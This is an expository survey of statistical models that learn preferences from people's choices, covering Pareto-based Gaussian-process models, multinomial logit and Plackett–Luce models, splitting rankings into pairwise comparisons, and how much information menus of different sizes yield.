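A shop seldom knows how many criteria a buyer has, so Benavoli and colleagues fit the model with one utility, then two, then three, and stop when an extra utility no longer improves predictions. They measure this with leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates the probability that a model fitted to all the other menus would give to the choice from the menu left out. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so a score closer to zero is better.

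Refitting the model for every menu would take too long. It is possible to estimate the result from S draws of the utilities from the full posterior instead. If pₛ is the likelihood of the choice from a particular menu under draw s, the estimated probability of that choice when its menu is left out is

S / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_S).

A few draws can have too much influence on this estimate. For example, two draws with likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.01 give an estimate of only 0.02. The method therefore smooths the largest weights using a Pareto distribution, which is unrelated to the Pareto rule.

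In the cosine and sine example, the scores for one to four utilities were −882, −34, −42 and −50 with 50 menus of three. The true number, two, also had the best score for 150 menus and for menus of five. Telling two utilities from three is a harder test than ruling out a single utility. With one utility, the factor for two chosen options is 1 − Φ(t) − Φ(−t), which is always zero, so the model excludes any chosen set with more than one option. The finite score of −882 presumably reflects a safeguard in the software.

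Finding the correct number of utilities takes a fair amount of data. In the 2021 version, Benavoli and colleagues repeated the test ten times for each sample size. The method chose the correct number, two, in four runs with 30 menus, six runs with 50 and all ten with 300. In the other runs, it chose too many. Having too many utilities reduced accuracy less than having too few. With 300 menus, the model predicted the exact chosen set 72% of the time with two utilities, 65% with three and 30% with one. Benavoli and Azzimonti therefore say the model works well as long as it has at least as many utilities as the person has criteria.

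The method estimates how many utilities are needed to predict a person's choices, which may differ from the number of things the person cares about. For example, if a laptop buyer also cared about a third score that always rose and fell with speed, that score would never change which laptops dominate which.

### A likelihood for the either-score rule

The second buyer from the earlier example doesn't know whether the laptop will be used at a desk or on trains, and takes whatever is best on either speed or battery life. Benavoli and Azzimonti also give a likelihood for these pseudo-rationalisable choices. The factor for pairs of chosen options stays the same, but the factor for a rejected option v becomes

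∏ᵢ [1 − ∏ Φ((uᵢ(v) − uᵢ(o))/σ)],

where the outer product is over the utilities i and the inner one is over the chosen options o. The inner product is the probability that v appears better than every chosen option on utility i. The whole factor is therefore the probability that v appears to lose to some chosen option on each utility, possibly a different option each time.

Suppose three options have utilities (0.2, −1.5), (−1.5, 0.2) and (−1, −1), and a person rejects only the third, a compromise between the other two. With σ = 1, the new likelihood is 0.77, while the Pareto likelihood is 0.43. As σ approaches zero, the new likelihood tends to 1 and the Pareto likelihood to 0.

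The two likelihoods are identical on a menu of two options. If the person takes o and rejects v, both reduce to D(o, v). If the person takes both options, both likelihoods contain only the factor that the formulas share. Data from pairs therefore cannot show which model fits better.

The new likelihood is also more permissive than the rule it is meant to represent, because it doesn't require each chosen option to come first on some utility. Given laptops a = (10, 0), b = (0, 10) and c = (4, 4), the second buyer should take only a and b. For small σ, the likelihood of this choice is close to 1, but so is the likelihood of taking all three, because none of them dominates another. Adding a factor for the probability that each chosen option comes first on some utility would fix this.

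Assuming the wrong choice rule can distort the fitted utilities. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated someone choosing from 200 menus of three cupcakes, drawn from 60 that differed only in the amount of butter. When the simulated person followed the either-score rule, the Pareto model misplaced the point where the two utilities cross, while the new model placed it correctly. They recommend the Pareto likelihood when the person does follow the Pareto rule, because it then gives more information from each choice.

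### How well the model predicts

Benavoli and colleagues compared their Gaussian-process Pareto model with the neural network of Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier on ten of the simulated optimisation problems, again with 40,960 menus of ten options. This time, they gave both methods the true number of criteria. The Gaussian-process model was significantly more accurate on choices outside the training data. The network's utilities often didn't fit even its training data. One likely reason is that the Gaussian-process model can adjust the utility of each training option fairly directly, whereas a network can change utilities only through weights that affect all the options.

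A second experiment tested whether it helps to let people answer "both". A computer assigned each of 30 options to one of two hidden types and generated three utilities: one for comparing options of the first type, one for the second type, and one for options of different types. In the forced version, the simulated person had to pick one option, using the utility for that pair's types, so the answers could form cycles. In the other version, the simulated person picked a single option only if it was better on all three utilities, and otherwise answered "both".

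The choice model learned from the second kind of answer, and three pairwise models learned from the first. On average, the choice model was more accurate than each of the three, whether the training data included all 435 pairs or only some of them. Adding utilities to the choice model improved its accuracy up to the true number, three, after which accuracy levelled off. When the computer generated only one utility, so that there was no conflict, the choice model matched the best pairwise model.

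Benavoli and colleagues conclude that letting people say they can't compare two options is better than forcing an answer. However, the models apparently had to predict different things, and part of the choice model's advantage may come from having easier answers to predict. Three independent utilities agree about a pair only a quarter of the time, so a model that always predicted "both" would be right about 75% of the time. In the forced version, a model that always predicted the first option would be right only half the time.

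The third experiment used five datasets of physical measurements, each with three outputs. One dataset records how a 3D printer's settings affect the roughness, strength and elongation of the printed part. A computer program made all the choices. It compared every pair of options, chose one alone if it was better on all three outputs, and otherwise chose both. Because the pairwise models can't use the answer "both", the program replaced it either with the option that was better on two of the three outputs or with the result of a coin flip. The table shows average accuracy.

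| Dataset | Choice model | Best pairwise model, majority of outputs | Best pairwise model, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM (3D printing) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| EDM | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Jura | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Slump | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The choice model did best on every dataset except Slump, where a pairwise model trained on majority answers reached 0.93. Perhaps the majority answers in that dataset were nearly consistent with a single utility. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that if a person resolves conflicts by weighting the criteria, the answers are consistent and ordinary pairwise models are as good as theirs. But coin flips are unpredictable by design, which puts the pairwise models at a disadvantage.

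The procedure for choosing the number of utilities also picked the true number, three, in all five repetitions on every dataset. In the one repetition with published scores, three utilities scored only slightly higher than two on EDM (−136 versus −138), but at least 32 higher on the other datasets.

These results show that the model can recover choices that follow the Pareto rule, but they don't show how often real people follow it. Because every menu had two options, the experiment also couldn't have distinguished the Pareto rule from the either-score rule.

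The 2021 version does include a test on menus of three, again with choices computed from measurements. The model had to predict the exact chosen set out of seven possibilities. Benavoli and colleagues compared the choice model with an "oracle", a Gaussian-process model that learned directly from the measurements.

| Dataset | Oracle | Choice model, 300 menus | Choice model, 100 menus |
|---|---|---|---|
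| Slump | 45% | 39% | 26% |
| Jura | 53% | 47% | 44% |
| Real estate | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| ENB | 77% | 77% | 74% |

With 300 menus, the choice model came within six percentage points of the oracle on every dataset, even though it learned only from which options were chosen. But the oracle's scores show that predicting a whole chosen set can be difficult even with direct access to the criteria.

### Using choices to find better options

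The model can also suggest new options, for example to the factory staff who can't put their requirements into words. In 2021 Benavoli and colleagues started with 20 random products and the choices from seven menus of five. The computer looked for a new product that might beat all the best ones so far. It offered this product on a menu with the four existing ones most likely to lose to it, updated the model with the answer, and repeated this for 80 rounds. The researchers kept menus to five options because they thought people couldn't efficiently compare more.

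The staff in this test were simulated too. On four of six standard problems, the method gradually approached the results of an established method that could measure every criterion directly. It did better on the other two, apparently because the established method searched poorly.

Azzimonti and colleagues point out that making a new product often costs more than comparing it with others, so their later version puts each new product on several menus. This gives the model more information for the same manufacturing cost.

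### Computing costs

For each utility, an exact calculation stores the covariance between every pair of options and inverts the resulting matrix. With t options, this takes memory proportional to t² and time proportional to t³, so doubling the number of options makes the inversion take eight times as long. On an ordinary laptop, each round of the 2021 search for better products took about 30 seconds at first and 180 seconds by the end.

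Computing the likelihood takes more computation as menus grow, but not dramatically more. If a person chooses c options from a menu of n, the Pareto likelihood requires c(c − 1)/2 comparisons among the chosen options and c(n − c) between chosen and rejected ones. Choosing four options from ten therefore requires 6 + 24 = 30 comparisons. The total can't exceed the number of pairs on the menu. Finding the most probable chosen set by checking every possibility is much slower, since a menu of ten has 1,023 possible chosen sets and a menu of twenty has over a million.

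For large datasets, Benavoli and Azzimonti recommend established shortcuts. One is to summarise each utility by its values at a few representative points. Another is to use only a random sample of the menus, utilities and comparisons at each fitting step.

### Later models

*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also lets users select as many options as they like, here images, but goes back to a single utility. Each image has a weight that increases with its utility, and the probability of selecting a set is proportional to the product of its images' weights. The model divides each product by the sum of the products over all nonempty sets. For weights w₁, …, wₙ, this sum equals (1 + w₁) × … × (1 + wₙ) − 1, so it can be computed without listing every set. Unlike in the Pareto model, a user can leave out an image without preferring any other, and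 selecting two images suggests that both are good, not that they are hard to compare.

Two papers apply the Gaussian-process choice model to AI safety. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concerns whether an AI system will let a person switch it off, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends that work. In both, the system has to learn the person's utilities from their choices. Using several utilities allows for outcomes that the person can't compare.

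If the criteria can be measured, there is less need to infer hidden utilities from chosen sets. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) fits a separate Gaussian process to each measured criterion, then uses pairwise comparisons to learn a single utility that combines them. For laptops with known scores, this could show how much speed a buyer would give up for longer battery life. It would not suit the buyer who refuses to make that trade, because no single utility represents that buyer's preferences.

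## Learning from a single pick out of a menu

A shop's sales records usually show only what each customer bought, not the full chosen set. One purchase reveals little, but thousands of purchases from the same menu show how often customers pick each option. Write P(x | A) for the chance that a customer picks x from menu A. This can describe one person whose choices vary from day to day, or a customer drawn at random from a varied population. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the two are formally equivalent. A person who draws a new utility function on each occasion and maximises it produces the same chances as a population whose members each maximise a fixed one.

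To predict picks from a menu that no customer has seen, the shop needs an assumption that connects the chances in different menus.

### Luce's axiom

In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of picking x over y are the same in every menu that contains both. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Suppose half of customers pick x from {x, y, z}, a third pick y and a sixth pick z. The odds of x over y are then 3 to 2. If the shop sells out of z, IIA implies that three fifths of customers will pick x and two fifths y.

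The axiom leads directly to a formula. Assume that every option has some chance of being picked, and let w(x) be the chance of picking x when all the options are available. By the axiom, the odds of x over y in any menu A are w(x) to w(y). The chances in A are therefore proportional to these weights, and they must add up to 1, so

P(x | A) = w(x) / Σ w(y),

where the sum covers every y in A. If we define utility as u(x) = log w(x), this becomes the multinomial logit model:

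P(x | A) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y)).

Multiplying every weight by the same number changes none of the chances, so picks can determine the utilities only up to an added constant.

For a menu of two options, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + exp(u(y) − u(x))). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons.

Under IIA, a few pairs are enough to predict choices from every larger menu. If customers pick x over y at odds of 3 to 2, and y over z at odds of 2 to 1, the weights must be 3, 2 and 1. With twenty options, 19 well-chosen pairs determine the chances for every menu. Any further pair can be used to test IIA, which is false in this example unless customers pick x over z at odds of 3 to 1. But as with Sen's conditions, answers about pairs alone can't confirm the assumption for larger menus.

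### Utility with Gumbel noise

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had taken a different approach in 1927. In his model, each option has a utility, random noise shifts that utility up or down on each occasion, and the person picks whichever option is then highest. Thurstone used normally distributed noise. If the noise is instead independent across options and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below t is exp(−e⁻ᵗ), the result is the multinomial logit model.

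Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, mention an equivalent description that uses exponential random variables, which makes the proof short.

1. Let U be the noisy utility of x, and let T = exp(−U). We can think of T as a waiting time. The option with the highest noisy utility has the shortest wait.
2. T is longer than t exactly when the noise is below −log t − u(x). Under the Gumbel distribution, the chance of this is exp(−w(x)t), where w(x) = exp(u(x)). The wait therefore has an exponential distribution with rate w(x).
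3. For x to finish first at time t, it must finish then and every other option must still be waiting. The probability density of this is w(x) exp(−Wt), where W is the sum of all the weights on the menu.
4. Adding up over all times t gives w(x)/W, which is Luce's formula.

McFadden adds a converse: if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel noise gives this formula. (McFadden calls it the Weibull distribution, a name that now usually refers to a different one.)

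The same waiting times produce rankings if we list the options in the order in which they finish. This is the Plackett–Luce model. The person picks a first option from the menu by Luce's formula, then a second from what remains, and so on. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the chance of the ranking x, y, z is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. Out of 60 people, we would expect:

| Ranking | People |
|---|---|
| x, y, z | 20 |
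| x, z, y | 10 |
| y, x, z | 15 |
| y, z, x | 5 |
| z, x, y | 6 |
| z, y, x | 4 |

In this table, 36 of 60 people rank x above y, the same three-fifths share that would pick x from {x, y}. Han and Xu (2023) call this property internal consistency in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*. It holds because the waiting times for x and y don't depend on whether z is on the menu.

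### The red bus and the blue bus

The multinomial logit model is convenient for predicting demand for new products. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) explains that a researcher can estimate how features affect utility from existing products, apply the estimates to a new product, and calculate its share. This method works poorly when the new product closely resembles an existing one.

Suppose half of all commuters take the car and half take a red bus. The bus company then introduces a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. Drivers have little reason to switch, so probably half of the commuters would still drive and a quarter would take each bus. But the model predicts that a third would choose each option. It gives the three options equal weights because commuters would split evenly in a choice between any two of them.

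*Conditional Logit Models* credits this example to McFadden. But the objection is older, and Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) trace it to Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960, a year after Luce's book. McFadden's survey has a version in which people choose between a pony and two bicycles.

Random utility models in general can describe these commuters, since they require only that people choose according to some ranking. But with them we can no longer use pairwise choices to predict choices from the larger menu. In each of the following populations, every pair splits 50–50.

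| Population | Share who take the car when all three are available |
|---|---|
| All six rankings are equally common | 1/3 |
| Half rank the car first and half rank it last, with each group evenly split on colour | 1/2 |
| Half rank red bus, car, blue bus, and half rank blue bus, car, red bus | 0 |

The last population is odd for commuters but not for laptop buyers. If half the buyers care only about speed and half only about battery life, the compromise laptop c gets half the picks when paired with either a or b, but none when all three are available.

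McFadden shows that, with three options, answers about pairs put bounds on how common each ranking can be. These answers also put bounds on how often each option is picked from all three. For example, if the answers fit logit weights of 3, 2 and 1 for x, y and z, then 40% of people prefer y to x and 25% prefer z to x. At most 60% can pick x from {x, y, z}, because anyone who picks x must also prefer it to y. At least 35% must pick x, because at most 65% prefer y or z to it. Every share between these limits is possible, including the logit prediction of 50%.

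Replacing Gumbel noise with another kind of independent noise doesn't solve the problem with the buses. If the three options have equal utilities and the noise has the same distribution for each, by symmetry each is still chosen a third of the time. McFadden concludes that no model can handle such cases if it gives each option a single average utility and takes no account of which options are similar.

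One solution is to let the noise be correlated, so that a commuter who is unusually keen on the red bus today is also keen on the blue one. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe the standard version, multinomial probit, which uses correlated normal noise. Suppose the three options have equal average utilities and equally variable noise, and only the buses' noise is correlated. The car's share is then 33% with no correlation, 45% with a correlation of 0.9, and close to 50% as the correlation approaches 1. In every case, a choice between any two of the options splits 50–50. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves the general result that no amount of pairwise data can reveal the correlations in this model.

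Pairs can be sufficient even without IIA. If we know that the noise is independent and normal with equal variance, the pairs determine the utilities and hence the picks from any menu, but the predictions differ from those with Gumbel noise. For example, suppose x beats each of nine equally good rivals 80% of the time in pairs. From all ten options, people would pick x about 31% of the time with Gumbel noise and 40% with normal noise.

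### Splitting a pick into pairs

Software for fitting pairwise comparisons is simple and fast, so researchers often convert choices from larger menus into pairs. For a single pick, they usually record that the chosen option beat each of the others. If someone picks x from {x, y, z}, the researcher records that x beat y and x beat z, but nothing about how y compares with z.

The person never answered those two questions, but under the multinomial logit model the method converges to the right utilities as the number of choices grows. Suppose 600 customers choose from {x, y, z}, and 300 pick x, 200 pick y and 100 pick z. After splitting, x beats y 300 times and y beats x 200 times. The 100 customers who picked z contribute nothing to this comparison. The odds of x over y are therefore 3 to 2, the same as the model predicts if the shop offered only x and y. The odds of x over z are 3 to 1, and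 the odds of y over z are 2 to 1.

This works for menus of any size. In the split data, x beats y as many times as people picked x from menus containing both, and likewise for y. By IIA, the odds of picking x rather than y are the same in each of these menus as in the pair alone.

With other noise, the result can be wrong no matter how much data there is. In the example with ten options and normal noise, people pick x about 40% of the time and each rival about 6.6%. In the split data, the odds of x over each rival are about 6 to 1, but the true odds in a pair are 4 to 1. A model fitted to these data would predict that x beats each rival 86% of the time instead of 80%. With only two rivals, the figure would be 81%, so the error depends on the size of the menu.

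*Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) proves that this is a general problem. If the noise is independent and symmetric, as normal noise is, the only consistent way to split a ranking into pairs is to use every pair in it. (A method is consistent if its estimates approach the true values as the data grow.) Using every pair works because the share of people who rank x above y is, by definition, the share who would pick x from the two. But a single pick from three or more options doesn't reveal the full ranking, so this method can't be used.

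### One pick counted many times

Even in the logit case, a researcher who treats the 1,200 pairs from the 600 customers as separate answers will be too confident. If someone picks x from ten options, the nine resulting pairs all depend on one decision. If x happened to appeal to that person more than usual that day, this could produce all nine wins at once.

Han and Xu prove that estimates that ignore this dependence still approach the true utilities if the comparisons connect the options well enough. Their proof covers full rankings split into all their pairs, where the same dependence arises. But the usual formula for the standard error is still wrong. For single picks from a menu of k equally good options, we calculate that the true standard error is √(k/2) times the reported one. The two are equal for pairs, but with ten options the true standard error is more than twice the reported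 one. A researcher who knows which pairs came from the same pick can correct this by treating each pick as one observation.

The dependence also matters when menus differ in size. Without adjustment, a pick from ten options contributes nine pairs and a pick from two contributes one, although the larger menu doesn't provide nine times as much information. Khetan and Oh recommend weighting each pair by one over the number of losers, so that every pick has the same total weight. The estimates are consistent with or without this adjustment, as long as all the pairs from one pick have equal weight, but good weights make them more accurate for a given amount of data.

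### Splitting rankings

A ranking can be split into pairs in more ways than a single pick can, and some of those ways give inconsistent estimates. In 2013 Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, worked out which common methods are consistent under the Plackett–Luce model. Using every pair is consistent, and so is comparing the top-ranked option with all the others. Comparing just neighbours in the ranking is consistent only if all the options are equally good.

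The 60 expected rankings show the difference. This table gives the odds that result from each method.

| Pairs taken from each ranking | x over y | x over z | y over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| First place against each of the others | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Neighbours only | 1.37 | 2.27 | 1.79 |
| First place against second place only | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Each of the others against last place | 1.78 | 3.89 | 2.19 |

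The true odds are 1.5, 3 and 2. Options next to each other in a ranking tend to be close in quality, and an option next to a much better one has usually ranked higher than it normally would. Comparing only neighbours therefore makes the options look more alike than they are.

The 2014 paper gives the exact rule for the Plackett–Luce model. A researcher who compares an option with one ranked below it must compare it with every option ranked below it. Together, these comparisons correspond to an ordinary pick from the options that remained. If the Gumbel noise is reversed, so that its longer tail is on the low side, an option compared with one ranked above it must be compared with every option ranked above it. This would suit a race in which the noise affects finishing times and the shortest time wins.

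A researcher would get the last row of the table by asking people only for the worst option and recording that it lost to each of the others. The odds in that row fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, because 1.78 × 2.19 = 3.89 apart from rounding. The researcher therefore could not tell from the pairs that the weights are wrong.

Khetan and Oh study this problem for partial rankings in general. They call an option a separator if the data show exactly which options rank above it and which rank below it, and at least one ranks below. Their rule uses only the comparisons between a separator and each option below it. In one of their examples, a person ranks a first, e fifth and f last, and says only that b is better than c among the three in between. This answer implies 13 pairwise comparisons, but only six are safe to use: a beats each of the other five, and e beats f.

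The alternative is to calculate the likelihood of the partial ranking exactly, by adding up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that fit it. This can be impractical because there may be too many of them. If a person says only which option comes tenth and which nine rank above it, those nine could be in any of 362,880 orders. Splitting avoids this calculation but loses some accuracy.

Khetan and Oh simulated partial rankings of 128 options at a time, drawn from 1,024. Their method's error kept falling as the data grew, while estimating from randomly chosen pairs was inconsistent. But they note that inconsistent methods can have smaller errors when data are scarce, because their estimates vary less.

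Azari Soufiani and colleagues' 2013 experiments also used 5,000 people's real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Using every pair gave better estimates than using only neighbouring pairs, but ordinary maximum likelihood did better than both. The comparison somewhat favoured maximum likelihood, because the researchers treated its estimate from all 5,000 rankings as the truth. They also suspected that the Plackett–Luce model doesn't fit the sushi data well, in which case there is no reason for the methods to agree.

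### When the original menus are lost

After splitting each pick into pairs, a researcher may keep only the pairs. Tang and Feng (2025) warn in *Beyond Pairwise* that reducing richer answers to pairs, a common practice in training language models, can distort people's preferences and discard useful information.

The 600 picks from {x, y, z} became 500 comparisons of x with y, 400 of x with z and 300 of y with z. A shop that asked 1,200 customers to compare one pair each, in those numbers, could have obtained the same table. Someone who sees only the table can't tell which happened, so they can't calculate the right standard errors or give each pick the right weight. They also can't switch to a model with different noise, because such a model interprets comparisons derived from menus of three differently from direct comparisons.

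Pooled pairwise comparisons also can't be used to check independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose 400 commuters choose between the car and the red bus, and 200 take each. Another 400 can also take the blue bus, and 200 drive while 100 take each bus. A researcher who knows the menus can see that the odds of the car over the red bus are 1 to 1 in the smaller menu and 2 to 1 in the larger one, which is strong evidence against IIA. If each choice is instead split into pairwise wins over the rejected options and the wins are pooled, the car beats the red bus 400 times and loses 300 times. The resulting odds of 4 to 3 are wrong for both menus, and they would change if the researcher had surveyed more commuters on one menu than on the other.

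## How much one answer teaches as the menu grows

A researcher who keeps the original menus still has to decide how large to make them and what to ask. A customer who sees four laptops could name the one they would buy, mark every one they would accept, or rank all four. A ranking contains more information than a single pick but takes more work.

### Counting the possible answers

One simple way to compare the formats is to count the different answers a person could give. If there are M possible answers, one answer carries at most log₂ M bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With a menu of k options, there are k possible answers if the person picks one option, 2ᵏ − 1 if they choose any nonempty set, and k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 if they rank all the options without ties. The table shows the maximum number of bits for each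 format.

| Options on the menu | Pick | Chosen set | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 21.8 |

With two or three options, a chosen set can convey more information than a ranking because it allows answers such as "either". With four or more, a ranking can convey more.

An answer reaches these limits only if every possible answer was equally likely beforehand. If a shop already knows that 90% of customers prefer one laptop to another, the next customer's answer carries only 0.47 bits on average. A chosen set can also carry much less information than its limit. A buyer with a single utility and no ties accepts exactly one laptop from every menu, so the shop learns no more from asking for the whole chosen set than from asking for a pick.

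When people never make mistakes, larger menus save a lot of questions. Finding the best of twenty options takes 19 comparisons between pairs, because each eliminates only one option. A pick from ten options eliminates nine, so three picks are enough. Finding the complete order takes more questions. There are 20! possible orders, and identifying one takes 61.1 bits, so in the worst case a researcher needs at least 62 comparisons between pairs or 31 picks from menus of four.

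### Predicting choices that contain no mistakes

Predicting most choices often takes fewer examples than predicting all of them. In *Learnability and rationality of choice*, Kalai (2003) studied people who always pick the option on each menu that is highest in a fixed ranking of N options. The number of examples needed to learn their choices grows only in proportion to N.

Here, "learn" has the precise meaning that *On the learnability of majority rule* (Salant, 2007) sets out for choices from pairs. The researcher sees choices from randomly drawn menus and finds any ranking that fits them all. With high probability, that ranking must correctly predict most choices from further menus drawn the same way. The result therefore assumes no errors or ties, and it does not guarantee correct predictions for menus that are rarely drawn.

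The reason for the proportion is easiest to see with pairs. Among three options, the answers to any two pairs can come out in every combination, but the answers to all three pairs can't, because a ranking rules out cycles. In general, any collection of more than N − 1 pairs among N options contains a loop. So the answers to at most N − 1 pairs can come out in every combination, and standard theorems convert this maximum into a number of examples.

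Salant extends the result to committees of three that vote on pairs by majority. Approximate prediction still takes a number of examples proportional to N, but exact prediction can require all N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose an observer knows the committee's choice from every pair of five options except 1 and 5, and all the known choices fit the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The committee may still choose 5 over 1, as it does if one member ranks the options in exactly that order, another moves 5 to the top and the third moves 1 to the bottom. If the observer knew that the committee followed a single ranking, the choices from the four neighbouring pairs would determine all the others. Salant notes that the same difficulty arises with one person who decides by a majority of several criteria, as the buyer of laptops p, q and r did.

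Learning a larger committee's choices takes more examples, at least in proportion to its number of members. Kalai (2001), in *Learnability and Rationality of Choice*, an earlier version of the 2003 paper, conjectured that when choices truly combine the preferences of a large society, no number of examples polynomial in N is enough. This must concern menus of more than two options, since the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, is itself polynomial in N. For pairs, Salant found that if a clear majority backs every decision, the number of examples needed is again proportional to N, however many people vote.

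Buyers who follow the Pareto rule are harder to predict than buyers with a ranking. Suppose twenty laptops are split into ten new models and ten old ones, and the buyer's only strict preferences are for some new models over some old ones. Any pattern of such preferences is transitive, because no laptop is preferred to one laptop and less preferred than another. So the buyer's answers to the 100 pairs of a new and an old model can occur in any combination, compared with 19 pairs for a buyer who has a ranking. For Pareto buyers, the number of pairs that can be answered in any combination grows with the square of N, the number of laptops. Limiting the number of utilities reduces the growth to about N log N.

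### Why a noisy pick is worth less than two pairs

Suppose one laptop out of ten is better than the other nine, which are equally good, and the shop doesn't know which one it is. If customers always chose the better laptop and chose at random between equal ones, one choice from all ten would identify the better laptop, giving the shop 3.3 bits of information. A comparison between two laptops chosen at random would give 0.2 bits, because it usually wouldn't include the better one.

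Now suppose customers pick by the multinomial logit model, and the better laptop has twice the weight of each of the others. Customers choose it from the full menu only 2 times in 11. One pick from all ten gives the shop 0.044 bits of information about which laptop is better, and one pick from a random pair gives 0.016. Noise reduces the full menu's advantage from a factor of 17 to 2.7. As the better laptop's lead shrinks further, the factor falls towards 1.8.

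Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine unknown quantities, explains the figure of 1.8. It is the covariance matrix of the derivatives of the answer's log probability with respect to each utility. Information from independent answers adds up, and the inverse of the total limits how precise an unbiased estimate of the utilities can be.

For a pick from k options with chances p₁, …, pₖ, the derivative with respect to the utility of option i is 1 − pᵢ if the person picks i and −pᵢ if they don't. Its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The sum of these variances, called the trace of the matrix, is

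1 − (p₁² + … + pₖ²).

If all the options are equally good, the trace is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for a pair, 0.75 for a menu of four and 0.9 for a menu of ten. A pick from ten options therefore gives as much information as 1.8 pairwise answers, and a pick from a menu of any size gives less than two pairwise answers would. The trace is a fair measure here because, if the researcher shows all the options together equally often, the total squared error is inversely proportional to it. If the researcher splits a pick from ten into nine pairs, the nine together contain only as much information as 1.8 independent pairs.

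The limit of two applies to evenly matched pairs, which are the most informative. Random pairs can be much less informative. Suppose ten options have weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Most random pairs then have a predictable result, and by the same measure a pick from all ten options is worth 3.3 random pairs. But almost all of the pick's information concerns the top few options, and a researcher who knew enough to compare only options with adjacent weights would get two thirds as much information from one pair as from the pick.

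### What a full ranking is worth

A Plackett–Luce ranking is a series of picks, the first from k options and the last from two. With equal utilities, the information in these picks adds up to

(1 − 1/k) + (1 − 1/(k − 1)) + … + (1 − 1/2) = k − Hₖ,

where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k is the k-th harmonic number. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, derive an equivalent formula. For four options H₄ is 2.08, so a ranking has a trace of 1.92 and is worth 3.8 independent pairs. The table gives the value of each answer in independent pairs, next to the number of pairs that a researcher gets by splitting the ranking.

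| Options on the menu | One pick | One full ranking | Pairs after splitting the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 14.1 | 45 |

The six pairs from one ranking give less information than four independent pairs because some of them follow from the others. The table has no comparable column for chosen sets because the multinomial logit model describes people who choose exactly one option.

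*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which concerns training robots from rankings of their behaviour, says that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure. Under the Plackett–Luce model with equal utilities, splitting loses little precision when rankings are short. Fitting a pairwise model to all six pairs from a ranking of four gives an estimate as precise as 3.6 independent pairs would, compared with 3.8 for fitting the full ranking. For a ranking of ten the figures are 12.3 and 14.1, and for very long rankings the loss approaches a quarter.

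Hajek and colleagues also consider splitting a ranking into pairs that share no options. These pairs are independent, so the usual standard errors are correct. But a ranking of ten options gives only five such pairs, which loses almost two thirds of the information.

### How many noisy answers a researcher needs

Fisher information describes the precision of estimates, but a researcher may only want to find a good option. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, worked out how many answers this takes when people pick by the multinomial logit model and the researcher can use earlier answers to choose each menu of k options. The researcher wants to find a near-best option among n, with a chance of failure of at most δ. An option is near-best if people would pick it over the true best more than ½ − ε of the time.

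Saha and Gopalan prove that for some utilities the number of answers must be at least a constant times

(n/ε²) log(1/δ).

The menu size k doesn't appear in this formula, and their methods come within a logarithmic factor of it. The difficult cases are those where the best option is only slightly better than the rest.

One of the methods shows why larger menus don't help much. In each round, the researcher repeatedly offers a provisional winner together with k − 1 new options. If one of the new options does clearly better, it becomes the provisional winner for the next round. Larger menus mean fewer rounds, about (n − 1)/(k − 1) of them. But each round takes (2k/ε²) log(2n/δ) answers, because among nearly equal options only about two picks in k go to the provisional winner or a particular rival. The two effects almost cancel. For twenty options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the method uses about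 51,000 answers with pairs and about 27,000 with all twenty options offered at once. The ratio is 1.9, which is exactly the ratio of the Fisher information in the two kinds of answer.

(Saha and Gopalan suggest as an informal explanation that a pick carries only about log k bits, not much more than a pair does. But log k keeps growing with the menu, while the saving stops at a factor of about two.)

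Larger menus can help more when many options are clearly inferior, since people can then dismiss several at once. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, give a guarantee that depends on the options' actual weights. With weights scaled so that the best option has weight 1, the number of answers needed from menus of k options is proportional to the average weight of the k best options, apart from a factor that grows slowly with k. If all the weights are close to 1, this average hardly changes with k. If every option but the best has weight 0.1, it falls from 0.55 for pairs to 0.19 for menus of ten.

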